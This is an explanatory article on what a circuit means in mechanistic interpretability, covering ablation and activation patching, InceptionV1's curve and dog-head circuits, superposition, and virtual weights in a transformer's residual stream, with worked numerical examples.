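# What a circuit is in mechanistic interpretability: features, components and the residual stream

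## Background: how a transformer computes and how its parts are tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network produces its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares this to turning a complicated binary back into source code that a person can read. The explanations usually take the form of circuits. A circuit is a portion of the network's computation, preferably a small one, that researchers propose as the explanation of a particular behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers disagree about what sort of portion it should be, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a rough idea of what the parts of a network are and how they are tested.

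### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. One of its basic units, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number called its weight, adds up the products, usually with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output of that function is the neuron's activation. A common function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −3, and no constant, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, and ReLU makes that 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations, written in order, form a vector. Researchers also use "activation" more loosely, for any vector the network computes on the way to its output.

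A vector of two numbers is an arrow in the plane, and a direction is an arrow of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8). The dot product measures how much of a vector lies along a direction, and it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the vector (3, 4), it is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For (4, −3), an arrow of the same length, it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, because the arrow is at right angles to the direction. The dot product depends on both coordinates, so here it falls from 5 to 0 even though the first coordinate rises from 3 to 4.

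A neuron's weighted sum is a dot product of its inputs with its weights, so each neuron measures its input along one direction. Many researchers suppose that a network also represents a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. On that view, the dot product of the activations with that direction measures approximately how strongly the concept is present. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this view as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Researchers usually call such a direction a "feature", though the word has other meanings.

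### One token's passage through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, usually "decoder-only" ones, which take the text so far and predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The example here is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", with each word counted as one token. The model computes its prediction of what comes next at the position of the last token, "in", so the explanation follows that position. The sizes given are those of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which circuit researchers have studied more than almost any other model.

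The first step is the embedding. The model looks up a vector for "in" in a table with one row per token, and adds a second vector that encodes the position. In GPT-2 small, these vectors have 768 entries. The resulting vector at "in" doesn't contain any information about the Colosseum yet.

An attention layer moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. At the position of "in", each head divides its attention among that position and all the earlier ones, in shares that add up to one. It then transforms the vectors at those positions and adds them together, weighted by those shares. A head that gives most of its attention to "Colosseum" brings information about the landmark to "in". Only attention layers move information between positions. *Formulation*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii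 (2024), describes attention as the communication between token positions.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer comes next and processes each position separately. It is made up of neurons in the sense given above, which Loftus and colleagues suggest thinking of as pattern detectors. Each neuron takes the dot product of the vector at its position with its incoming weights, then applies the nonlinear function to get its activation. It contributes a fixed vector of outgoing weights, scaled by that activation. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries. At that ratio, each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons.

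Each attention layer and each MLP layer adds its output to a running vector at every token position, the residual stream. GPT-2 small goes through the pair, attention and then MLP, twelve times. (It also rescales the vector before each layer, a step that most circuit analyses leave out of their equations.)

At the end, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at "in" with a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary. These dot products are the logits. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose "Rome" has a logit of 14, "the" 11 and "Paris" 10. If those were the only three tokens, their probabilities would be 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding 1 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

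Researchers often measure a model's preference between two tokens by the difference in their logits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible completion is "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Probabilities are a less steady measure of what one part of the model contributes, because adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the probability was before (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

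### Drawing the computation as a graph

We can draw any such computation as a directed graph. Each node represents something the network computes, and an edge from one node to another means that the second uses the output of the first. The graph for a single pass through the model has no loops, because computation runs only from the input towards the logits.

The edges in a graph of the model must match which parts feed into which, but the person drawing the graph decides what counts as a node. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) list some of the options, including whole attention heads and MLP layers, the separate inputs of a head, individual neurons, and a separate node for each token position. With heads and MLP layers as nodes, GPT-2 small has 156 nodes (144 heads and 12 MLP layers), besides the input and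 the output. Splitting the MLP layers into neurons replaces the 12 MLP nodes with 36,864. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, has a single setting for this choice, and the finer option takes more compute.

Giving each token position its own copy of every node also increases the number of edges. Conmy and colleagues worked with a graph of GPT-2 small that had about 32,000 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) makes these copies, and its graph of the same model has about 590,000 edges for sentences like the Mary-and-John example. The equivalent graph of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, has over 25 million.

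Choosing the edges also takes some judgement. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so the first layer's output is still part of the sum that the last layer takes as input. Many researchers therefore draw an edge straight from the first layer to the last, although the model's code never passes a value directly between them. An early node can then affect the output both directly and through nodes in between, and which effects count as direct depends on which edges the researchers draw.

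Any part of a network that somebody takes as a node is, in the vocabulary used here, a component.

### Ablation

The graph shows which components could affect which others, but finding out which ones do affect a given answer takes an experiment. The basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers run the model on a prompt, replace one component's activation with another value, recompute everything after it, and measure how the logits change. They mainly use three replacement values. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and resampled ablation uses the component's activation on another prompt.

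The three can give quite different results for the same component. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The Colosseum is in" one attention head adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" and 1 to that of "Paris". The rest of the model adds 9 for each city and 11 for "the" (the sentence could go on "the centre of Rome"). After "The Louvre is in", the head adds 1 for "Rome" and 5 for "Paris", and the rest of the model adds the same as before. Half the landmarks in the reference set are in Rome and half are in Paris, so the head adds 3 for each city on average. Suppose also that no later component reacts to this head.

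| Head's output on "The Colosseum is in" (invented logits) | Rome | Paris | the | Rome minus Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 14 | 10 | 11 | +4 |
| Zero | 9 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Mean over the reference set | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Value from "The Louvre is in" | 10 | 14 | 11 | −4 |

With zeros in place of the head's output, the model no longer outputs a city. With the mean, it still outputs a city but favours neither of the two. With the value from the Louvre prompt, it outputs "Paris". The head had been making city names in general more likely, and the correct one especially. Zeros removed both effects, while the mean removed only the second. Recording only the last column would miss this difference, because zeros and the mean give the same result there.

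Wang and colleagues, studying GPT-2 small, argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results in practice. They instead used mean values, taken over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves what is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a head outputs some name, and removes information about which name it is.

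In *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing interpretability hypotheses, Lawrence Chan and colleagues objected to mean replacements because an average of many activations may be a value that no real input produces. The network never learned to handle such a value, so performance may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the component's importance. In the table, no prompt makes the head add 3 to both cities, but a random draw from the reference set would always give a real case, with either Rome or Paris ahead by 4. (Chan and colleagues call this random draw resampling, while Heimersheim and Nanda use the term for a replacement from a prompt that the experimenter chose deliberately.) *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option, "optimal ablation", where the replacement is the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance.

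The choice of replacement value matters a great deal in some experiments and not at all in others. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing between 71 and 95% of the edges left models of 410 million parameters and more with under 0.4% accuracy. When means were used instead of zeros, the circuits kept between 14 and 68%, on the kind of input used to find them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines "off-by-one addition", where every sum in the prompt's examples is one too large and the model picks up the pattern. Ablating a set of attention heads reduced accuracy on this task to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. The result was the same with zeros, means and values from an ordinary addition prompt. The replacement value may matter more when more of the network is replaced, since ablating a few heads probably disturbs the model much less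 than ablating most of its edges.

### Activation patching

The last row of the table is an example of activation patching, in which the replacement comes from a second prompt that the experimenter chose. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as two prompts and three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" to get the normal answer. In the third run, the experimenter uses the Colosseum prompt again with one saved activation in place of the original, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Researchers usually repeat this last step for every layer and position.

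Unlike plain ablation, patching lets the experimenter choose what to test by choosing the second prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts of the model that track the language, while patching from the Louvre prompt locates those that process the landmark. But patching cannot detect what the two prompts have in common. If a component signals "a city name comes next" and has the same activation on both prompts, swapping one activation for the other changes nothing, however much the answer depends on it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation for this reason. Its circuits omit fewer necessary parts than circuits found by patching, but the paper acknowledges that mean ablation is a weaker test than sampling replacements from the component's activations on ordinary text.

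The direction of the patch also matters. Here, the Colosseum run is clean and the Louvre run is corrupted. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") shows whether the original activation was necessary for the model's answer. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that the two tests measure different things. In their example, components A and B feed into C, and only C feeds the output.

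- If C needs both A and B, noising any one of the three breaks the answer, so noising finds them all. Denoising A does nothing, because B is still corrupted, and the same goes for B. Only denoising C restores the answer.
- If either A or B is enough for C, it is the other way round. Denoising any of the three restores the answer. Noising A does nothing, because B still does the job, so noising finds only C.

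The second case occurs in real transformers, where some heads take over when others fail. They tend to compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. An important head can therefore look much less important than it is, though it seldom looks completely unimportant.

Researchers can test edges as well as nodes by sending the replaced activation to one later component and the original activation to all the others. They can then remove the nodes and edges that make no difference, leaving a much smaller graph that still produces the behaviour. But in the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers choose the graph before they patch anything. An experiment on attention heads can identify which heads matter, but it can't show whether heads were the right things to test. Someone who starts from neurons or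 directions will arrive at a different small graph for the same behaviour in the same model, which leaves open which nodes and edges should be called the circuit.

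## Circuits as subgraphs of features

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI treated features as the nodes of a circuit and the network's weights as its edges. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers had trained on categories including about a hundred breeds of dog. According to Distill, the journal that published their work, the network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one by one.

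### The 2020 definition

In their main text, Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a "computational subgraph" consisting of a set of features and the weighted edges that run between them in the original network. Their glossary fills in the details:

- A node is a neuron or a direction, which they define as a linear combination of the neurons in one layer.
- Two nodes have an edge between them if they are in adjacent layers.
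- The weight of an edge between two neurons is simply the network's own weight. Between two directions *n*₁ and *n*₂ it is *n*₁*Wn*₂ᵀ, where *W* is the matrix of all the weights from the earlier layer to the later one.

Suppose two adjacent layers have two neurons each and no constants. The first earlier neuron has weights 2 and 0 to the two later neurons, and the second has weights 1 and −1. These weights form the matrix *W*. If the earlier feature has direction *n*₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and the later feature has direction *n*₂ = (0.8, 0.6), multiplying *n*₁ by *W* gives (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, 0.6 × 0 − 0.8 × 1), or (2, −0.8). The dot product of this with *n*₂ is 1.6 − 0.48 = 1.12, which is the weight of the edge between the two features. If both directions are single neurons, such as (1, 0) and (1, 0), the formula gives the ordinary weight between those neurons, 2.

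The formula leaves out ReLU, which matters more for edges between directions than for edges between neurons. The weight between two neurons still gives exactly what the earlier neuron contributes to the later one's sum, but a direction can combine several later neurons, and ReLU acts on each of them separately. For example, earlier activations of (0.6, 0.8) produce the sums 2 and −0.8. ReLU turns the second into 0, so the activation along *n*₂ is 1.6 instead of the 1.12 given by the formula. An edge between directions is therefore an approximation, even when the weights used to calculate it are exact.

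In the same glossary, a feature is any "scalar function of the input", meaning anything that gives one number per input. A *meaningful* feature responds to a property people can put into words, such as a floppy ear. Read literally, the definition of a circuit therefore covers any set of neurons and the weights between them, whether or not it explains anything. The explanatory part comes from three claims that Olah and colleagues make alongside the definition: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and people can understand them, that people can also understand the circuits they form, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models, which they call universality. They describe the claims as deliberately speculative and the evidence for universality as anecdotal. For instance, they had seen curve detectors in four vision models.

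They also offer the claims as both empirical and normative, as claims about what networks are like and about how it is useful to understand them. Either kind of claim could hold without the other. If many neurons turned out to have no clear meaning, the empirical claim would be in doubt, but features might still be the most useful units available. Someone could also accept that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors and still think that some other unit gives better explanations.

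### The curve detector circuit

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron at every position in the image with the same weights. An edge between two neurons therefore has a grid of weights, one for each position of the earlier neuron relative to the later one.

One early layer, called 3b, contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and less sophisticated curve detectors in the layer before. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the grid is 5 × 5. Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights in it, arranged in the shape of the curve itself, with small negative weights or zeros around them. For an arch-shaped curve, the grid might look like this (the numbers are invented):

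| Position of the early detector | 2 left | 1 left | same column | 1 right | 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| same row | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 down | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the early detector has an activation of 1 at the five positions with positive weights and 0 elsewhere, the later neuron's sum is 6. If the same five activations are two rows lower, the sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. So the later neuron responds to small pieces of arch only when they lie along a larger arch. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve, so a piece that bends the wrong way lowers the sum.

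We need the names of the two neurons to read the grid's 25 numbers as a rule for detecting a curve. The rule is to check each point along the arc for a shorter curve running the same way, and to subtract for any that run the opposite way. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah compares the weights to the code of a program and the neurons' names to its variable names. The other detectors in the family follow the same rule, with the pattern of weights rotated to match each detector's orientation. When the two neurons are slightly misaligned, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where they align better.

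The published grids simplify in two ways. Many of these neurons sit behind a bottleneck, where one small layer of weights feeds a second. Olah and colleagues multiply the two layers together and ignore the ReLU in between, so the edge comes from a product of two weight matrices rather than a single weight in the network. They also leave out what they call a long tail of smaller connections to other features.

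### The dog-head circuit

A second example spans four layers and ends in neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, and each inhibits the other. The final neurons take input from both. Position matters here too, because a detector for a head with a neck has positive weights from the head detector only on the side where the head should be.

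The weights show that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then combines the results. A simpler network could have ignored direction and detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The weights don't show that the separate detectors are the only route, and Olah and colleagues mention more direct paths from the parts of a head to the final detectors.

### Testing the nodes and the edges

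In a circuit of this kind, the neurons may not detect what their names suggest, or the weights may not do what the researchers think they do. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors. Four concern the neurons: computer-generated images optimised to activate them, photographs that activate them, drawn curves, and photographs rotated step by step until one detector stops firing and the next begins. The other three concern the circuit: its weights look like a method for detecting curves, later neurons use the curve detectors to build circles and spirals, and a hand-written version also detects curves.

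*Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, contains the most detailed tests of the curve-detecting neurons. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they showed the right curve, an imperfect one, an opposing one or none. The neuron under study fired in 11% of cases, mostly weakly. When it fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve. Weak firing was harder to interpret, so the team weighted each case by the size of the activation. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation.

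That leaves a lot unexplained for a neuron that is supposed to detect only curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling mistakes, and they found faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had marked as having none. Drawn curves gave much cleaner results, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. But tiny changes in a drawn curve's angle or curvature caused large swings in activation, so the team called the detectors fragile.

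Olah and colleagues propose a test of whether researchers understand a circuit's edges, which is whether they can predict what happens when they edit its weights. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), a set of slides by Olah, reports one such edit, in which removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector from InceptionV1 made it misclassify animals that faced right. This fits the two-pathway account, since removing a detector that ignored direction should have affected animals facing either way.

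The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit from the explanation alone. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues compare InceptionV1's curve detectors with a set whose weights they wrote themselves. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of them set around 50,000 parameters without looking at the original network. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program starts with simple edge detectors and combines them into rough lines, then into proper lines and early curves, and finally into curve detectors. At each stage the positive weights follow the outline of the shape. A short program is enough because most of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, which Shah says reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

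The artificial neurons responded much as the natural ones do to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the team's account describes a working method of curve detection. Ablation couldn't have provided this evidence, since it can show that a neuron matters without showing what the neuron computes. The similar responses are weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses that method and no other, because different weights can produce similar responses. That claim depends on the resemblance between the hand-written weights and the real ones.

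Shah notes that the copy was not robust to colours and textures, whereas *Curve Detectors* reports that the natural neurons mostly ignore both. That tolerance presumably comes from weights that the explanation leaves out, and the long tail of small connections is an obvious candidate.

A later experiment is another reason not to dismiss small connections. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes pruning a vision network down to the connections that matter for one category, then scoring how well the pruned network does the job of the category's output unit. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score. The score often peaked above the full network's, at a median of 188% of it, with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle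 conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes this inhibition. If so, a small subgraph can perform a task very well and still be an inaccurate account of how the full network performs it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are harder to understand than the curve detectors. According to Olah's slides, his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. Some of the others were hard to understand even when studied. One neuron in a later layer responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but nothing that cats and cars have in common. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic.

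Polysemantic neurons make a circuit's edges hard to interpret, as well as its nodes. Suppose a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings. A single weight has to serve for all 5 × 5 = 25 connections between meanings. If it is +2, all five of the earlier neuron's meanings raise the later neuron's activation, and it is impossible to tell from the weight which of the 25 pairings are useful and which are side effects. With a third such neuron in the chain, there are 125 combinations. An algorithm can't be read off these weights as it could with the curves.

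One circuit in InceptionV1 suggests that polysemantic neurons can arise because a network mixes features it has already separated, rather than by an accident of training or because the network has concepts that people lack. A middle layer contains a neuron that detects cars, with positive weights from window detectors at the top of its receptive field and from wheel detectors at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own.

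Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves neurons. A layer with *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. Features can share neurons with little interference as long as they seldom occur together. For example, a layer with two dimensions (whose activations can be negative) can represent three features, cars, dogs and boats, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5.

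- With only a car in the image, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU in the next layer turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the car comes through cleanly.
- With a car and a dog, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The next layer still registers the right two, at half strength.
- With all three, the directions cancel out and the next layer receives nothing.

In a 2023 talk, Olah described small artificial networks in which a two-dimensional layer stored only two features when all of them were present all the time, but as many as five when each was rare. He said a neural network behaves like a larger network, with one neuron per feature, folded into a smaller space.

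The 2020 definition still holds under superposition, since its nodes may be directions, and "car" can be a direction across the dog neurons. But researchers can no longer find the nodes by inspecting neurons one by one. A team can inspect 10,000 neurons, but it can't inspect every direction in a layer, because there are infinitely many. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project and returns to the same network with sparse autoencoders, which learn a set of directions from the activations.

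### Three meanings of "feature"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "feature", because the 2020 definition of a circuit changes with its meaning. Researchers use the word for a property of the input, a direction in the activations, or a unit learned by a training procedure. One respondent in the forum thread *What is a circuit?* says early papers confused the first two, and recommends "feature" for the property and "latent" for the network's internal representation of it.

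If features are properties of the input, the car circuit has the nodes "window", "wheel" and "car", and its edges express the rule that windows above wheels are evidence of a car. The edges have no numerical weights until someone finds where the network represents each property. But this definition allows two networks to share a circuit. The universality claim depends on it, because a direction in one network's coordinates has no counterpart in another's.

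The drawback is that the nodes depend on what people think to look for. *Curve Detectors* gives an example from a later layer, a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. It looked like an impure curve detector until photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Olah said in 2023 that he didn't want human understanding to be part of the definition of a feature. He would prefer to call a feature a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but admitted he couldn't define this properly.

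If any direction counts as a feature, anyone can calculate the weight of every edge without relying on human judgement. But the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is then a node, and so is a direction halfway between "car" and "dog". The same network therefore has endless circuits, and the definition gives no basis for choosing the one that explains it.

A sparse autoencoder narrows the choice of features to a finite list of directions, learned so that few are active at once. Researchers name these directions only afterwards. The circuit depends on how the autoencoder was trained, so two teams using different settings may draw different circuits for the same network. Some learned units also replace part of the network's computation. Transcoders, for example, stand in for a whole MLP layer, so the edge weights come partly from the transcoder instead of entirely from the original network.

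Whichever of these are the nodes, the 2020 definition allows edges only between adjacent layers. This works for InceptionV1, where a neuron can affect a distant layer only through the layers in between, but not for a transformer, where the residual stream connects each layer directly to all later ones. The 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small form 276 directly connected pairs of layers, and the definition would allow edges between only 23 of those pairs.

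## The residual stream as a shared channel

Elhage and colleagues derived a rule for edges that fits transformers. They think of the residual stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing itself.

### Virtual weights

Consider a single token position. If *x*₀ is the embedding, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in order, the stream after *n* layers is

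*x*ₙ = *x*₀ + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

The next layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a reading matrix *R*. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up the results, so the layer's input is

*Rx*ₙ = *Rx*₀ + *Rf*₁ + *Rf*₂ + … + *Rf*ₙ

with one term for the embedding and one for each earlier layer. (This leaves out layer normalisation, the rescaling before each layer.) An MLP layer's output is in turn its writing matrix *W* times the activations *a* of its neurons, so its term is *RWa*. The product *RW* contains the virtual weights between the two layers. Each entry gives the amount that one unit of activation in an earlier neuron adds to the weighted sum of a later neuron, just as an ordinary weight does for neurons in adjacent layers of InceptionV1.

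The number of layers in between makes no difference to this product, so edges can join layers that aren't adjacent. The virtual weights between the first and last MLP layers of GPT-2 small form a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of about 9.4 million numbers, none of which are stored in the model's files. Elhage and colleagues point out that few architectures allow such virtual weights. Even ResNets, image networks with similar additive connections, apply nonlinear functions to the stream itself or each time a layer reads from it.

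The longest such connection runs from the embedding to the logits. Its virtual weights are the product of the embedding matrix and the matrix that produces the logits. They give each token's effect on the logit of every next token when no layer intervenes, so this path can only capture which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues found that it often covers pairs that no general grammatical rule predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

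Connections between different token positions must pass through an attention head, so the product also includes the head's own matrices. Each head therefore adds another set of virtual weights, which apply at whatever positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the weight grids of a convolutional network, such as those of the curve detectors, which had one weight for each relative position. Here each head takes the place of a relative position. The correspondence is exact if a head always attends to the previous token.

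### A three-dimensional example

Suppose the stream has three dimensions. Component A writes along (1, 0, 1), component B writes along (0, 1, 0), and a later neuron reads with weights (1, 2, −1). The virtual weight from A to the neuron is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the one from B is 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. A writes to two coordinates that the neuron uses, but their effects cancel, so the neuron receives nothing from A.

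If the embedding is (1, 0, 0), A has an activation of 3 and B has an activation of 2, the stream is (1, 0, 0) + (3, 0, 3) + (0, 2, 0) = (4, 2, 3). The reader's sum is 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. The embedding contributes 1, A contributes 0 and B contributes 4.

Now rotate the space by replacing the first two coordinates (*x*, *y*) of every vector with (0.6*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*):

| | Original | Rotated |
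|---|---|---|
| A writes along | (1, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8, 1) |
| B writes along | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Reader's weights | (1, 2, −1) | (−1, 2, −1) |
| Stream | (4, 2, 3) | (0.8, 4.4, 3) |
| Virtual weight from A | 0 | 0 |
| Virtual weight from B | 2 | 2 |
| Reader's sum | 5 | 5 |

The rotation has changed all four vectors, but both virtual weights and the reader's sum are the same. Applying the same rotation to all the matrices that read from or write to the stream would leave the whole model's behaviour unchanged. This is what Elhage and colleagues mean by saying that the stream has no privileged basis. The second coordinate held only B's output before the rotation and holds a mixture of A, B and the embedding afterwards, so the architecture gives no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

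The activations of MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 90 degrees gives (0, 1). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the neurons would therefore change what the network computes. Work on InceptionV1 could start by examining individual neurons, but the individual coordinates of a residual stream don't provide a similar starting point.

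### Bandwidth, persistence and deletion

Anything in the plane at right angles to (1, 2, −1) has no effect on the reader in the example, and A's output lies in that plane. With more dimensions, layers can send separate messages this way, by writing to subspaces that some later layers read and others don't. An attention head in GPT-2 small writes to only a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so up to twelve heads could write without overlap.

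But the model has 144 heads, as well as neurons. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the shortage of dimensions with layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer. If each MLP layer has four neurons per dimension of the stream, the 25 layers up to that point have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the 25 layers after it. All communication between these two groups at that point has to pass through the stream, so it has to share dimensions, as features do in superposition. However, in large models, Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and the final matrix are mostly concentrated in a small fraction of the dimensions.

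Whatever a component writes also stays in the stream until another component cancels it. Suppose a neuron with ReLU reads along (0, 1, 0) and writes along (0, −1, 0). In the example, it reads B's 2 and adds (0, −2, 0), which changes the stream from (4, 2, 3) to (4, 0, 3). A later reader now gets 1 instead of 5. If B's activation had been negative, the neuron would have output zero and left the stream unchanged, so deletion can depend on the input.

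Elhage and colleagues found what they call "hints" that some components in real models may free up space in the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read.

Because of deletion, researchers who draw edges from virtual weights can connect two components even when one has no overall effect on the other. In the example, the virtual weight from B to the later reader is still 2, but the path through the deleting neuron contributes −2, so the total effect is zero. A virtual weight measures only the direct path between two components. To find the total effect, researchers also have to add the contributions of the indirect paths, most of which pass through nonlinear functions.

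### The logit lens

The stream seems a natural thing to study because everything passes through it. The logit lens, proposed by the LessWrong user nostalgebraist, applies the model's final matrix to the stream after an early layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show how the prediction develops.

Suppose the reader's weights (1, 2, −1) are the final vector for the token "Rome". The logit lens then gives "Rome" a logit of 1 after the embedding, 1 after A, 5 after B and 1 after the deleting neuron. Each step here is a single component, so the change in the logit at each step is that component's contribution. A real layer contains many components, and the lens shows only their combined effect. If one head adds 10 to the logit and another head in the same layer subtracts 10, the lens shows no change from those two heads.

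Elhage and colleagues use the same linear structure but conclude that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". Because the stream is a sum, they can multiply out the weights to connect each contribution to the logits or a later component. This also avoids the bandwidth problem. A vector carrying hundreds of overlapping messages is hard to interpret, but each product of weights involves only one writer and one reader. The circuit's nodes are therefore the components that write to and read from the stream, and the stream provides the edges.

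A single pair of MLP layers has millions of virtual weights to examine, whereas the logit lens gives one list of tokens per layer and position, which a person can read in seconds. The lens is still useful for quickly checking when a prediction appears, but it doesn't show what produced it.

### Objections to the linear picture

Layer normalisation is the most obvious departure from the derivation. Before each layer reads the stream, the model subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Only the division is a problem, because the divisor depends on every coordinate. The other steps are fixed linear operations and constants, which researchers can multiply into the neighbouring matrices.

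For simplicity, suppose the model only divides the stream by its length. If B alone writes (0, 1, 0), the length is 1 and the reader gets 2. If A also writes (2, 0, 2), the stream becomes (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and the reader gets only 0.67. A has cut the reader's input by two thirds even though the virtual weight from A to the reader is zero.

Elhage and colleagues reply that the divisor is the same for every term in a given reader's input, so researchers can compare the contributions of several writers to the same reader on the same input. They can't easily compare paths that go through different sets of layers, since each layer has its own divisor. The divisors also tend to grow with depth. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the stream gets larger with depth, so any one layer's share of it shrinks. The same virtual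 weight can therefore pass less signal to a late layer than to an early one.

The claim about privileged bases is open to a different objection. Rotating a trained model doesn't change its behaviour, but training may be more likely to produce some rotated versions than others. Trained language models often have a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. One possible cause is that common training algorithms, such as Adam, adjust the step size separately for each weight, so they update a rotated model differently from the original.

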